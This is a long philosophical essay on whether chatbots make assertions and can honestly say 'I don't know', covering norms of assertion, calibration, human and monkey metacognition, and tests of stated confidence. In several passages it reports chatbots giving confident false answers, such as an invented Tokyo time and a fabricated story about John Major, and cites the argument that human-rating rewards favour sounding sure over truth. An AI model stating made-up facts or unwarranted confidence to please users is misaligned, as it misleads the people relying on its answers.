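The most common objection to the knowledge norm is that it is too strong. Suppose a traveller reads the official timetable and tells a stranger that the train leaves at 9:05, but the timetable contains a misprint. The traveller doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. Defenders of the norm reply that the traveller broke the rule and has a good excuse. Critics answer that this multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper, and that almost any counterexample could be dismissed in the same way. (Jason Stanley thinks the norm is too weak, if anything, and that speakers should be certain.)

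The standard may also vary from one context to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists several philosophers who take this view, including Sanford Goldberg, who holds that the standard depends partly on what the people in a conversation can reasonably expect of one another. This view fits chatbots fairly well, because the same chatbot recommends films and answers questions about drug doses, and few users would want one standard for both.

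### What the norms require of a hedged answer

Instead of answering flatly, a model can say "probably Vienna", give a percentage or say that it doesn't know. We could treat these replies as weaker acts than assertion, with weaker rules, or as ordinary assertions with a different content. In the second case, the norms of assertion apply to that content.

| Norm | "Urban was born in Vienna" | "Probably Vienna" | "I am 80% sure it was Vienna" | "I don't know where" |
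| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The model knows he was | It knows that Vienna is likely | It knows that its confidence is 80% | It knows that it doesn't know |
| Truth | He was | Vienna is likely on its evidence | Its confidence is 80% | It doesn't know |
| Belief | It believes he was | It believes that Vienna is likely | It believes that its confidence is 80% | It believes that it doesn't know |
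| Reasonable to believe | It has good reason to believe he was | It has good reason to think Vienna likely | It has good reason to think its confidence is 80% | It has good reason to think it doesn't know |

Taken literally, "I am 80% sure" is about the speaker, and none of the four norms requires answers with this label to be right 80% of the time. If Llama's internal confidence in Zara was only 0.15, as Liu and colleagues estimated, its answer contained two false statements, one about Urban and one about how sure it was. "I am 15% sure it was Zara" would have been a true report of the model's confidence, even though Zara is the wrong city. By contrast, "there is an 80% chance that it was Vienna" is a claim about Urban given the available evidence, and a model that makes such claims needs to be calibrated to be trustworthy. People who read "I am 80% sure" in a chatbot's answer presumably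 want to know about Urban, so they need the number to be calibrated as well as sincere.

Saying "I don't know" can also break a norm. A model that knows the capital of Austria but says it doesn't has asserted something false. A model like Albert, who knows his history dates but thinks he is guessing, would meet the belief norm by saying "I don't know" but break the truth and knowledge norms. Silence breaks none of these norms, because they limit when a model may assert something but don't require it to speak. A complete standard for abstention therefore also needs a rule for when a model should answer.

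When someone asks whether the obscure chemist won a Nobel Prize, the knowledge norm forbids a flat "no" but allows "almost certainly not, since very few chemists win one". The hedged answer shows the reader what kind of evidence the model has, which a bare "99.9%" would not.

### Whether models assert at all

All this assumes that a chatbot's answers are assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find it hard to say whether they are, because there is a good case on both sides.

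There are reasons to treat a chatbot's statements as assertions. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them largely because they often are. Chatbots also seem to use sentences for different purposes, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. The complaint that a model hallucinates makes sense only if the model presented a falsehood as fact, so nobody makes it about fiction. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can usually defend, explain or retract a claim when someone challenges it.

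Many theories of assertion, however, require a mind. The speaker must understand the words and be capable of believing or disbelieving them. On Paul Grice's account, the speaker must also intend the hearer to form a belief partly by recognising that very intention, which requires some grasp of other minds. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models lack this grasp because they can't learn or understand causal relations. That premise is a strong empirical claim about models. Williams and Bayne also doubt that ordinary adult conversation meets Grice's conditions, since people often talk without working out what their listener is thinking.

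Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make a different objection, which doesn't depend on what models understand. They set two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that their purpose is to be true or informative, and the people who interact with the system must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next word doesn't meet the first requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but nobody can sanction them.

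As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and human ratings shape how models behave. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility can't be bad for them. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people press a button enough times to report wrong readings. The thermometer is in a sense sensitive to its credibility, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything.

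The thermometer example shows that assertion takes more than tracking and sensitivity. It doesn't show that a speaker must have something to lose, because a thermometer also can't give a reason for its reading or withdraw it when someone produces a better one, and a chatbot can do both. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a promise to answer for a claim is empty if nothing happens to whoever breaks it. That reply has some force, but the lack of consequences is a reason for hearers to be careful about trusting the speaker, rather than to deny that the speaker is asserting anything. People do assert things to strangers they will never meet again.

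Williams and Bayne describe a dilemma in which anyone who denies that chatbots assert should explain why they seem to, and anyone who accepts it has to answer the objections. Cappelen and Dever suggest that current theories of assertion are too closely modelled on humans but, as Williams and Bayne point out, haven't supplied a better one. Others treat the chatbot as a proxy, like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, and he is responsible for the request. But no one at Meta decided to tell anybody that Urban came from Zara, so no one is obviously in the father's place. Fintan Mallory suggests that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can talk. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot differ from a calculator only in being a better prop.

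Their own solution is that chatbots are proto-asserters. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, with partial understanding and little grasp of the rules. Chatbots, too, have some features of asserters fully, some partly and some not at all. I find this the most sensible description of what chatbots can do, but it doesn't settle what standard their answers should meet. People don't hold a toddler to the knowledge norm, but they also don't ask her about drug doses, as they do chatbots.

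### The argument from respect

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present models can't assert because they can't respect the people they talk to. Respect here means a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. For example, when someone asks you the way to the station, respecting them involves caring about getting the directions right.

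The argument is roughly as follows. Cooperative speakers have this respect for each other, and models are incapable of it, so models can't be cooperative speakers. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge the way successful human assertions do, and that requires being able to cooperate, so models can't assert anything.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that models are incapable of respect, which Almotahari supports with a test. In a joint activity, a partner who is shown respect has a duty to return it, because otherwise they are taking advantage of the other. You owe a person an apology or an explanation if you walk away in the middle of their sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes from the lack of any such duty that the chatbot had no respect for you.

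The test doesn't seem to establish this. We may owe the chatbot nothing simply because it can't be hurt or wronged, and it could still be reliably disposed to work out what the user wants and to get it right. Almotahari anticipates something like this and replies that a state that can't create obligations would lack the significance of respect. But in the argument, respect both explains how the hearer comes to know something and gives the hearer duties to the speaker. A disposition could explain the hearer's knowledge without creating those duties.

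Whether models assert also depends on what we mean by "assertion", which Almotahari reserves for the cooperative human way of passing on knowledge. Almotahari allows that very young children, who also don't assert in this sense, can pass on knowledge in another way. Models might do so too, as macaques do with reliable calls. So even if the argument succeeds, a reader could learn from a chatbot where Urban was born.

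### The charge of indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what they say is true. A typical case is a politician who tells every town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Fisher (2024) explains in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that Hicks and colleagues separate "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't need that intention. They count the mere absence of an attitude to truth as indifference, so a system without a mind could be indifferent.

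This counts too many things as indifferent. A good thermometer has no attitude to the temperature, and a printed encyclopedia has none to history, but it would be strange to warn people about either for that reason. The test should be whether the process that produces the answer responds to the facts. Fisher raises the separate problem that something without intentions may not count as saying anything, in which case it can't be indifferent to what it says.

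Fisher keeps the core of the charge but rewords it, so that a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth. She argues that models can do this but don't have to. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story in which he climbed out soaked and smiling in front of photographers. Given the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had started to check its answers.

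One pair of replies is weak evidence for that. The second reply could differ because of random sampling, or because training made the model more sceptical of odd stories about politicians without making it check this one. Her definition is still an improvement, because researchers can look inside a model to investigate whether it assesses a claim before giving it. Pointing out that models learn to predict the next word can't settle that question, and Millière and Buckner call the mistake of thinking it can the redescription fallacy.

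*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames a later stage of training, in which human ratings determine the reward. A model without access to a calendar may say that a meeting is at 3 pm because users like getting an answer, and the reward then favours politeness over truth. This worry is reasonable for any reward that depends only on whether people like the answer, but it applies much less to one that depends on whether the answer is correct. The argument is therefore more about particular training methods than about models in general.

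Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher and other critics haven't fully answered the charge on its own terms, and that the charge has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge instead draws on philosophical accounts of what artefacts are for, which seem a better basis for criticising chatbots than their attitudes. If part of a chatbot's function is to give correct answers, as Butlin and Viebahn allow for some models, then a false answer is a malfunction, and we can criticise it as one without deciding whether the chatbot cares about the truth.

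### If an answer only works like an assertion

Chatbots may not make assertions, even if their answers affect readers as assertions do. The philosopher Neri Marsili thinks there are several legitimate notions of assertion and that chatbots satisfy them to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict. If a notion requires a mind and chatbots lack one, norms about what the speaker believes would not apply to their answers.

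Norms about what the hearer gets from the answer would still apply. Some philosophers already give the hearer a role in the norm for people. Charlie Pelling, for example, holds roughly that an assertion should be fit to give the hearer knowledge. Mallory (2023) compares chatbots with measuring instruments, which can give us knowledge without asserting anything. Combining the two ideas gives a usable standard, on which a chatbot should answer without qualification only when someone who trusted the answer would come to know it. Answers it gives with "80%" confidence should be right about 80% of the time, and it should say "I don't know" when an unqualified answer would be unreliable.

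This standard is in some ways stricter than the norms for human speakers, because an honest but badly calibrated claim of 80% confidence fails it. It may be too strict. If Pritchard is right that trust in generative AI is never enough for knowledge, no unhedged answer from a chatbot would meet the standard, and chatbots would always have to hedge or give users a way to check.

An instrument also can't be held responsible for a mistake. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr points out that someone who tells you the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to you in particular for the truth of that statement. When a chatbot tells you this and is wrong, nobody seems to have that responsibility. Löhr rejects the suggestion that the owner has it, and concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and prefers the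 second option.

A less drastic option, at least for stated confidence, is to hold the developer responsible for how often answers marked "80%" turn out to be right, as a manufacturer is responsible for the accuracy of its thermometers. The developer can't foresee each false answer, but it can measure that rate. A misinformed customer could then complain to the developer, though they still wouldn't get the apology that Löhr thinks a speaker owes them.

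### Whether models recognise the norms

A model could have learned how people use "know" and "believe" without being an asserter itself. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o, on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact, built from 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false. In one prompt, the user said "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asked whether they believed this. The answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that it couldn't tell.

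In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Suzgun and colleagues reported that models, on average, confirmed that a user held a belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone else, they got 80.7% right. The gap between the two false-belief scores suggests that part of the problem was a habit of correcting users, since a model that couldn't tell belief from fact should have done badly on both. The researchers also found that models didn't robustly grasp that only truths can be known. The models date from 2024, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

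In an October 2026 experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested newer models on something closer to the norms of assertion. The twelve models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. For each of 200 propositions, the models judged whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to sincerely say a Moorean sentence, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They also judged a harmless version, ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction, ending "but it isn't".

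Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the sentence made little difference, so the models hadn't just memorised its wording.

Zheng and colleagues then tested a version in which a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she is reading the first half aloud, not asserting it. The models accepted the sentence more often than when she asserted it, by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without. The classroom setting might have made any sentence seem more acceptable, so there were two controls. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't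 believe that", where Robin isn't reading the first half, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most models were therefore responding to the difference between reading and asserting.

To find out which norm the models follow, the researchers described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things: the proposition, its negation, that she didn't know, or the Moorean sentence. The ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted a belief norm better than a norm of asserting what one's evidence justifies. In the skywalk case, where Robin has good evidence that the skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it, nearly all the models expected her to say that it is not safe. The K2 models' ratings, with reasoning on, fitted both norms equally well.

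This probably doesn't reveal a norm. The models were rating what Robin was likely to say, and a frightened person on a skywalk probably would say that it isn't safe, whether or not she should. Someone who accepts the knowledge norm could give the same ratings, since people often break norms. The finding does show that the models predict that people will say what they believe, even when the evidence is against it.

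The same models also acted as listeners. Given one of the four statements, they rated how likely it was that Robin was in each situation. A listener that reasons from what a speaker would say should rule out every situation in which the speaker would never use the sentence. The models often failed to do this. As speakers, several ruled out Robin using the Moorean sentence on the skywalk, but as listeners they took the sentence as a sign that she might be in that situation. With reasoning on, such mismatches occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where the speaker had ruled out the sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, the range was 2% to 34%.

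The models' written reasoning suggests why. When they judged the Moorean sentence without any context, they rejected it in 70% of their chains of reasoning by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. They never worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although Lackey's account allows Robin to say it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

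This conclusion is tentative because, as they acknowledge, written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. The comparison is also with an ideal listener, and real people who hear a strange sentence may well guess at a situation in which they would never have said it themselves. The more important limit for stated confidence is that every question was about Robin, so a model could judge her perfectly and still tell users that it is 98% sure of Zara.

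## The argument that a model without a knowledge-tracking part cannot honestly say "I don't know"

Llama could have answered "I don't know" when researchers asked it where Joseph Urban came from. On most accounts of knowledge this would have been true, since the model named the right city only seven times in twenty. But a parrot that squawks "I don't know" at the same question also gets it right, and nobody would credit the parrot with admitting its ignorance. Several writers think that a language model's "I don't know" is no better than the parrot's. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

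1. To say "I don't know" honestly, a system must register that it doesn't know, and say so for that reason.
2. Registering this takes a component that keeps track of what the system knows.
3. A model trained to continue text has no such component.
4. So a model's "I don't know" is only more text, and isn't honest.

The conclusion follows if "component" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. None of the writers below sets out all four steps, but all accept some version of step 3.

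### Who makes the argument

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. It compares human judgement with how a language model works in seven stages, one of which is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. People notice errors, estimate how sure they are and sometimes withhold judgement, and even young children can admit that they don't know something. On this view, models "must predict" and have no internal monitors for any of this, so when a model writes "I'm not sure", there is no confidence signal behind the words.

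That last contrast is weaker than it sounds. A model has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". The claim about monitors is more serious, but the paper infers it mostly from the fact that training maximises the probability of the next word. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy.

Vandeventer and colleagues make the more limited claim that a language model has no natural way to abstain. They define abstention as declining to report a value when the evidence available for a query falls below a stated threshold, and they say only that a model doesn't decline "by default". Engineers could still impose abstention from outside, as the paper accepts they can do with calibration, by adding a program that measures the strength of the model's evidence and replaces weakly supported answers with "I don't know".

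In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025), Jan Broersen argues, without relying on defaults, that chatbots' knowledge doesn't guide what they do. He grants that they have knowledge in the pragmatic sense in which a book contains it. When a system acts on its knowledge, he says, different knowledge would most likely have made it behave differently. Yet a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. He also got a chatbot to agree that it should comply with users' special requests, but when he then asked it to stop responding, it responded.

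Broersen's main evidence is a thought experiment. If someone trained a model on books that misstate the rules of chess but describe only legal games, the model would learn both patterns. It would play legally and recite the wrong rules, and nothing in it would signal a conflict. Broersen concludes that knowledge and behaviour are only correlated in ordinary chatbots too. The two usually agree because the people who wrote the training texts acted on what they knew. Further training can strengthen the correlation but can't make it causal.

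Broersen says that chatbots have no introspective access to their own abilities, and that what they tell users about these abilities comes from their developers. If that is right, they plausibly have no access to their own ignorance either. But Broersen doesn't discuss "I don't know" directly, and he exempts truth-telling from the disconnect, because stating facts is the behaviour that leads us to credit a chatbot with knowledge.

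Broersen's thought experiment is not enough to support his conclusion. Someone could build a car whose brake pedal isn't connected to the brakes, but this wouldn't show that the pedals in ordinary cars only correlate with stopping. People can also learn a false rule alongside a correct practice. Many English speakers learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition, but they still do so every day. Broersen responds to such human examples by arguing that people who notice a contradiction will explain it or change something, whereas a chatbot apologises only because it was trained to. That may be a real difference in how people and chatbots handle contradictions, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot's knowledge never guides its behaviour.

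His explanation of the correlation also works less well for ignorance than for chess. What human authors know could explain why a chatbot's moves agree with the rules it recites, but their ignorance doesn't explain well why it would say "I don't know" to the right questions, because its gaps differ from theirs. For example, many people have known where Urban came from, but Llama doesn't reliably know. A model that abstained on easy questions it would get wrong, and answered hard ones it gets right, couldn't have learned to do so just by imitating which questions people find difficult.

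Some engineers agree that language models lack a knowledge-tracking part and try to add one. Gupta and Choudhary (2025), in *Fact Grounded Attention*, write that language models "do not know what they know", and connect one to a database of verified facts. When a question mentions a product in the database, the system adjusts the model's computation to favour the stored facts. If a learned gate assigns a high enough probability that the question calls for facts, the system also blocks every word that is inconsistent with them. On 1,107 questions about phones, laptops and electric cars, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered 6.3% correctly by itself and 99.7% with the database and a trained gate.

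This is a good way to supply facts, but it doesn't help the model admit when it doesn't know something. A correct answer is guaranteed only if the database contains the fact and the system has identified the product correctly. Otherwise the system uses the model's own probabilities, biased towards any facts it has retrieved. A designer could make it say "I don't know" whenever the database has no entry, but then it would also say this about everything the model had learned elsewhere.

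*What if AI Knew When to Say "I Don't Know"?* (2026), by Kurt Seifried of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, raises a more general problem with added parts. Seifried agrees that a model doesn't track the standing of its claims "as a first-class thing", and he thinks outside checks can help. But if the added layer can't assess the evidence any better than the model it supervises, he writes, "you've just moved the same problem up a level." He leaves open whether models could learn to do the tracking themselves.

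### What the premises claim

The claim that an honest "I don't know" requires registering one's ignorance is about what honesty means, so a convincing counterexample could refute it but an experiment could not. *The Polite Liar* describes a commercial chatbot that was asked in October 2024 what time it was in Tokyo. It replied that it was 3:47 pm, and admitted that it had no access to the time only when the user challenged it. Suppose it had instead said "I don't know" straight away, because it had learned that it has no clock. That would seem honest, even though the chatbot would have relied on a general fact about itself without checking whether it knew this particular time. The claim survives this example because the chatbot would still have registered its ignorance in a way, but the example shows that registering ignorance is fairly undemanding.

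Step 2 is harder to classify because "component" can mean several things. It could mean a distinct module that only measures what the system knows, as a car's fuel gauge only measures fuel. It could also mean a signal that arises from the system's ordinary workings and affects what it does. A driver without a gauge can tell from a spluttering engine that fuel is running out, although nobody designed the spluttering to measure fuel. Or it could mean only that the system is more likely to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know.

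| Meaning of "component" | "Registering ignorance takes a component" | "A model has no such component" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A distinct module | Empirical. A person or animal that abstains honestly without a module would refute it | Empirical, and true of the usual design. A module that formed during training would refute it |
| A signal that affects whether the system answers | Conceptual. It nearly follows from step 1 | Empirical. An internal state that tracks ignorance, and changes how often the model abstains when researchers alter it, would refute it |
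| A correlation between abstaining and not knowing | Plausible, but a correlation isn't enough for honesty | Empirical. A model that abstains more on questions it would get wrong would refute it |

Much of the argument's appeal comes from using "part" in two senses, a purpose-built module and any internal signal. A system can honestly admit ignorance only if something in it registers that ignorance, and nobody built a module for this into Llama. Both claims are plausible, but a signal could register ignorance without a dedicated module. To use "part" in one sense throughout, a defender of the argument has to show either that only a module could register ignorance or that models also lack such a signal.

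The correlation is the easiest of the three to test in models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports mixed findings on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Even a strong correlation could come from a crude habit, such as saying "I don't know" about everyone with an unusual name. Researchers have to look at a model's internal activity to find out whether it has the signal.

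A knowledge-tracking module wouldn't be enough for honesty either. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that has 70% confidence in each of fifty answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so readers can't tell how confident it is. If training rewards models for sounding sure, as the paper argues, adding a module would change little until the rewards changed too.

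### How people know that they don't know

People can serve as a test of whether honest abstention requires a knowledge-tracking part, since they often say "I don't know" honestly. Psychologists have studied a closely related ability called the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that something is in your memory even though you can't recall it at the moment. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, in which participants who couldn't recall an answer could predict fairly accurately whether they would recognise it.

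Hart explained this by proposing a monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, which would save people from searching for things that aren't there. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares the monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone opening it. If people have such a directory, then a person who says "I don't know" is reporting that it has no entry, and people have roughly the module that the argument says models lack.

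Koriat doesn't think people have a knowledge-tracking part. On his account, people find out whether they know something by trying to remember it. The attempt brings up fragments and associations, and people judge whether they know the answer by how many come to mind and how easily. They can't directly check whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones should also strengthen the feeling of knowing.

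To test this, he showed thirty students forty strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After naming the colours of words for 18 seconds, the students reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for the trial if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to pick out the string from a list of eight, and tried to pick it out. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

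| Letters reported | Average rating | Strings recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

These figures fit either theory, since a directory would also produce higher ratings for strings that people remembered better. The wrong letters help more in distinguishing the theories. When Koriat compared trials on which students had reported the same number of correct letters, ratings were higher on the trials with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, although wrong letters generally went with worse recognition. On two trials, a student reported the whole of the previous string instead of the current one, and the ratings on those trials averaged 90.

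If people can't tell right fragments from wrong ones, it may seem surprising that their ratings were any good. Koriat's explanation is that most of what comes to mind is correct. In this experiment 88.8% of the reported letters were right, so simply having more letters was a good sign. The feeling of knowing is accurate mainly because memory is. (Correct fragments also tend to come more easily, which gives people another indirect clue.)

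This predicts that the feeling should mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. In an earlier study, Koriat asked people to match pairs of English opposites with pairs in unfamiliar languages, and deliberately included many misleading items. People who felt surer were more often right on items that most people matched correctly, but more often wrong on items that most people matched incorrectly. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* extended the result to general knowledge. Questions that readily brought answers to mind produced a stronger feeling of knowing, whether or not people could recognise the right answer.

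People can also reject a question before searching their memory for long. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that people first respond to how familiar the question seems, and that what comes to mind matters only later, if the question seems familiar enough. On this account, someone who has never heard of Joseph Urban can say "I don't know" almost at once because the name is unfamiliar. This resembles the model's habit with unusual names, except that the habit depends only on what the name looks like. The person's reaction would change if they read a book about Urban, because it depends on their own memory.

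If Koriat is right, an honest "I don't know" can be an inference from the by-products of trying to answer. A language model's computation has by-products too. For example, Llama's twenty answers were spread across many cities, which is a fairly good clue that it doesn't know where Urban came from. But Llama may not use such clues at all, and its stated confidence of 0.98 in Zara suggests that it doesn't use them well.

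A defender of the argument could reply that something still has to make the inference. Koriat describes a monitoring process that works on whatever the search leaves behind, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research on neural systems for detecting errors and estimating confidence. These systems may be the module. Koriat's experiments don't rule this out, because they concern what information the process uses, not whether one part of the brain carries it out. But such a module would be much less special than a directory of everything one knows. It would only have to use ordinary clues to influence the reply, and the next-word objective doesn't obviously prevent a model's later layers from learning to do that with the results of its earlier ones.

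### Monkeys that decline a test

An animal can decline a test even though it can't say "I don't know". In an experiment that Robert Hampton published in 2001, rhesus monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less attractive food reward, and on others they had to take the test. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that they were right more often on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys also declined tests after long delays and stayed accurate on the ones they took.

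Hampton's monkeys seem to have chosen to take the test when they still remembered the image, because they did better on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same delay. A monkey that had only learned to decline after long waits, without consulting its memory, would have done no better on the chosen tests.

Another experiment, by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace, tested something closer to stated confidence. Monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find the one that reappeared among nine. After answering, they touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

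Later studies support Hampton's findings. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reviews some in which monkeys tended to decline when the experimenters hadn't shown them any image to remember. Researchers still disagree about what goes on inside the animals. Hampton (2019) thinks that some of this behaviour rests on introspection of private mental states. A simpler explanation might be that a weak memory makes declining more attractive, without anything in the monkey representing that it has forgotten.

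The simpler explanation is worse for the missing-component argument. If it is correct, the weak memory itself leads the monkey to decline the test, without a separate component to track what it knows. It seems fair to object that the monkey isn't being honest when it declines, because it isn't trying to tell anyone anything. But then the monkey lacks an intention to communicate, and if models lack one too, a knowledge-tracking component wouldn't supply it.

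### Two limits on any knower

Even a knowledge-tracking module that detected every internal clue perfectly couldn't always determine whether the model knew something, because knowledge depends partly on the world. The traveller who read the misprinted timetable didn't know when the train would leave, but nothing in the traveller's mind would have been different if the timetable had been right. So someone can fail to know something without being in a position to know that they don't know it.

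A database has the same limit. Gupta and Choudhary count 14 as the correct number of processor cores in Apple's M3 Max chip, but Apple sold 14-core and 16-core versions. A system with that entry would treat the question as answerable and give an answer that is wrong for some computers. An internal component can track things that usually go with knowledge, such as strong evidence or stable answers, but it can't track knowledge itself without error.

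The other limit concerns things that one does know. It is tempting to think that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, which philosophers call the KK principle. Timothy Williamson argues against it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), with the example of a man who looks at a distant tree and can judge its height only roughly. Suppose the tree is 2,000 centimetres tall. The man's eyesight is too poor to tell neighbouring heights apart, so if the tree were one centimetre tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't zero centimetres tall, and likewise for every other pair of neighbouring heights. He is aware of this limitation. If the KK principle were true, he could reason as follows:

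1. He knows that the tree isn't 0 cm tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if the tree were 1 cm tall, he wouldn't know that it isn't 0 cm tall.
4. So he can work out, and come to know, that the tree isn't 1 cm tall.

The same reasoning takes him from 1 cm to 2 cm, and eventually to the conclusion that the tree isn't 2,000 cm tall. But the tree is 2,000 cm tall, so he can't know that it isn't. Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false. At some point the man knows that the tree isn't a certain height, but doesn't know that he knows it.

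Some critics doubt that someone can still have knowledge after two thousand deductions, since a small risk of error at each step could add up to a large one. Others, including Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco, defend versions of the principle. But if Albert knows the date of Queen Elizabeth's death while thinking he is guessing, his case is a counterexample to the principle, and it doesn't depend on the tree.

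### A fair standard of honesty

Requiring a model to say "I don't know" exactly when it doesn't know would be unfair, because no person could meet that standard. The traveller and Albert are both wrong about what they know, and neither is dishonest. A more reasonable requirement is that a speaker's "I don't know" should depend on their best clues about whether they would be right, so that different clues would have led to a different reply. If a speaker meets this requirement and still misjudges what they know, the mistake is a failure of accuracy rather than honesty.

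The parrot fails this test, and so does a model with a fixed rule against giving out birthdays. A person who searches their memory, finds nothing and says so passes, whether or not they have a knowledge-tracking module. Llama would pass if the spread of its possible answers, or some other signal that tracks its ignorance, led it to abstain about Urban. If it has such a signal but still states 98% confidence in Zara, it fails. Adding a knowledge-tracking module wouldn't help if the module didn't affect the reply.

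Critics could say this standard is too easy to meet, because a calculator that shows an error message for division by zero seems to meet it. The calculator does respond to its own limits, but most people would call it reliable rather than honest. If honesty also requires an intention to tell the truth, whether a model can be honest depends on whether it has intentions, which the missing-component argument doesn't address. The standard still separates an "I don't know" that tells a reader something about the model's knowledge from one that doesn't.

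The argument also allows for an honest "I don't know" when an outside program substitutes that reply for a model's weak answers. If the program measures how far the model's repeated answers agree, the two together can detect when the model doesn't know, even though the model alone can't. The user who receives the reply is interacting with both the model and the program.

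## Behavioural tests of stated confidence

One answer can't show whether Llama's 98% confidence in Zara was bad luck or typical of the model, so behavioural tests use hundreds or thousands of questions. Researchers ask a model questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer, mark the answers right or wrong, and calculate calibration error and AUROC.

The design of the test can affect the result. The model may choose from a list of options or answer freely, and it may state its confidence with the answer or in reply to a separate question. The tester also has to decide how closely an answer must match the answer key to count as correct.

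### The first large test

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In one test, the models chose between lettered options, and the researchers used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated over a wide range of subjects, but both accuracy and calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

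For open questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability of the token "True", which they called P(True). This is the hybrid method that Steyvers and Peters describe. P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming, and it usually worked better when the prompt also included several other answers the model had given to the same question. If those answers conflict, as Vienna, Ljubljana and Budapest would, there is good reason to doubt all of them.

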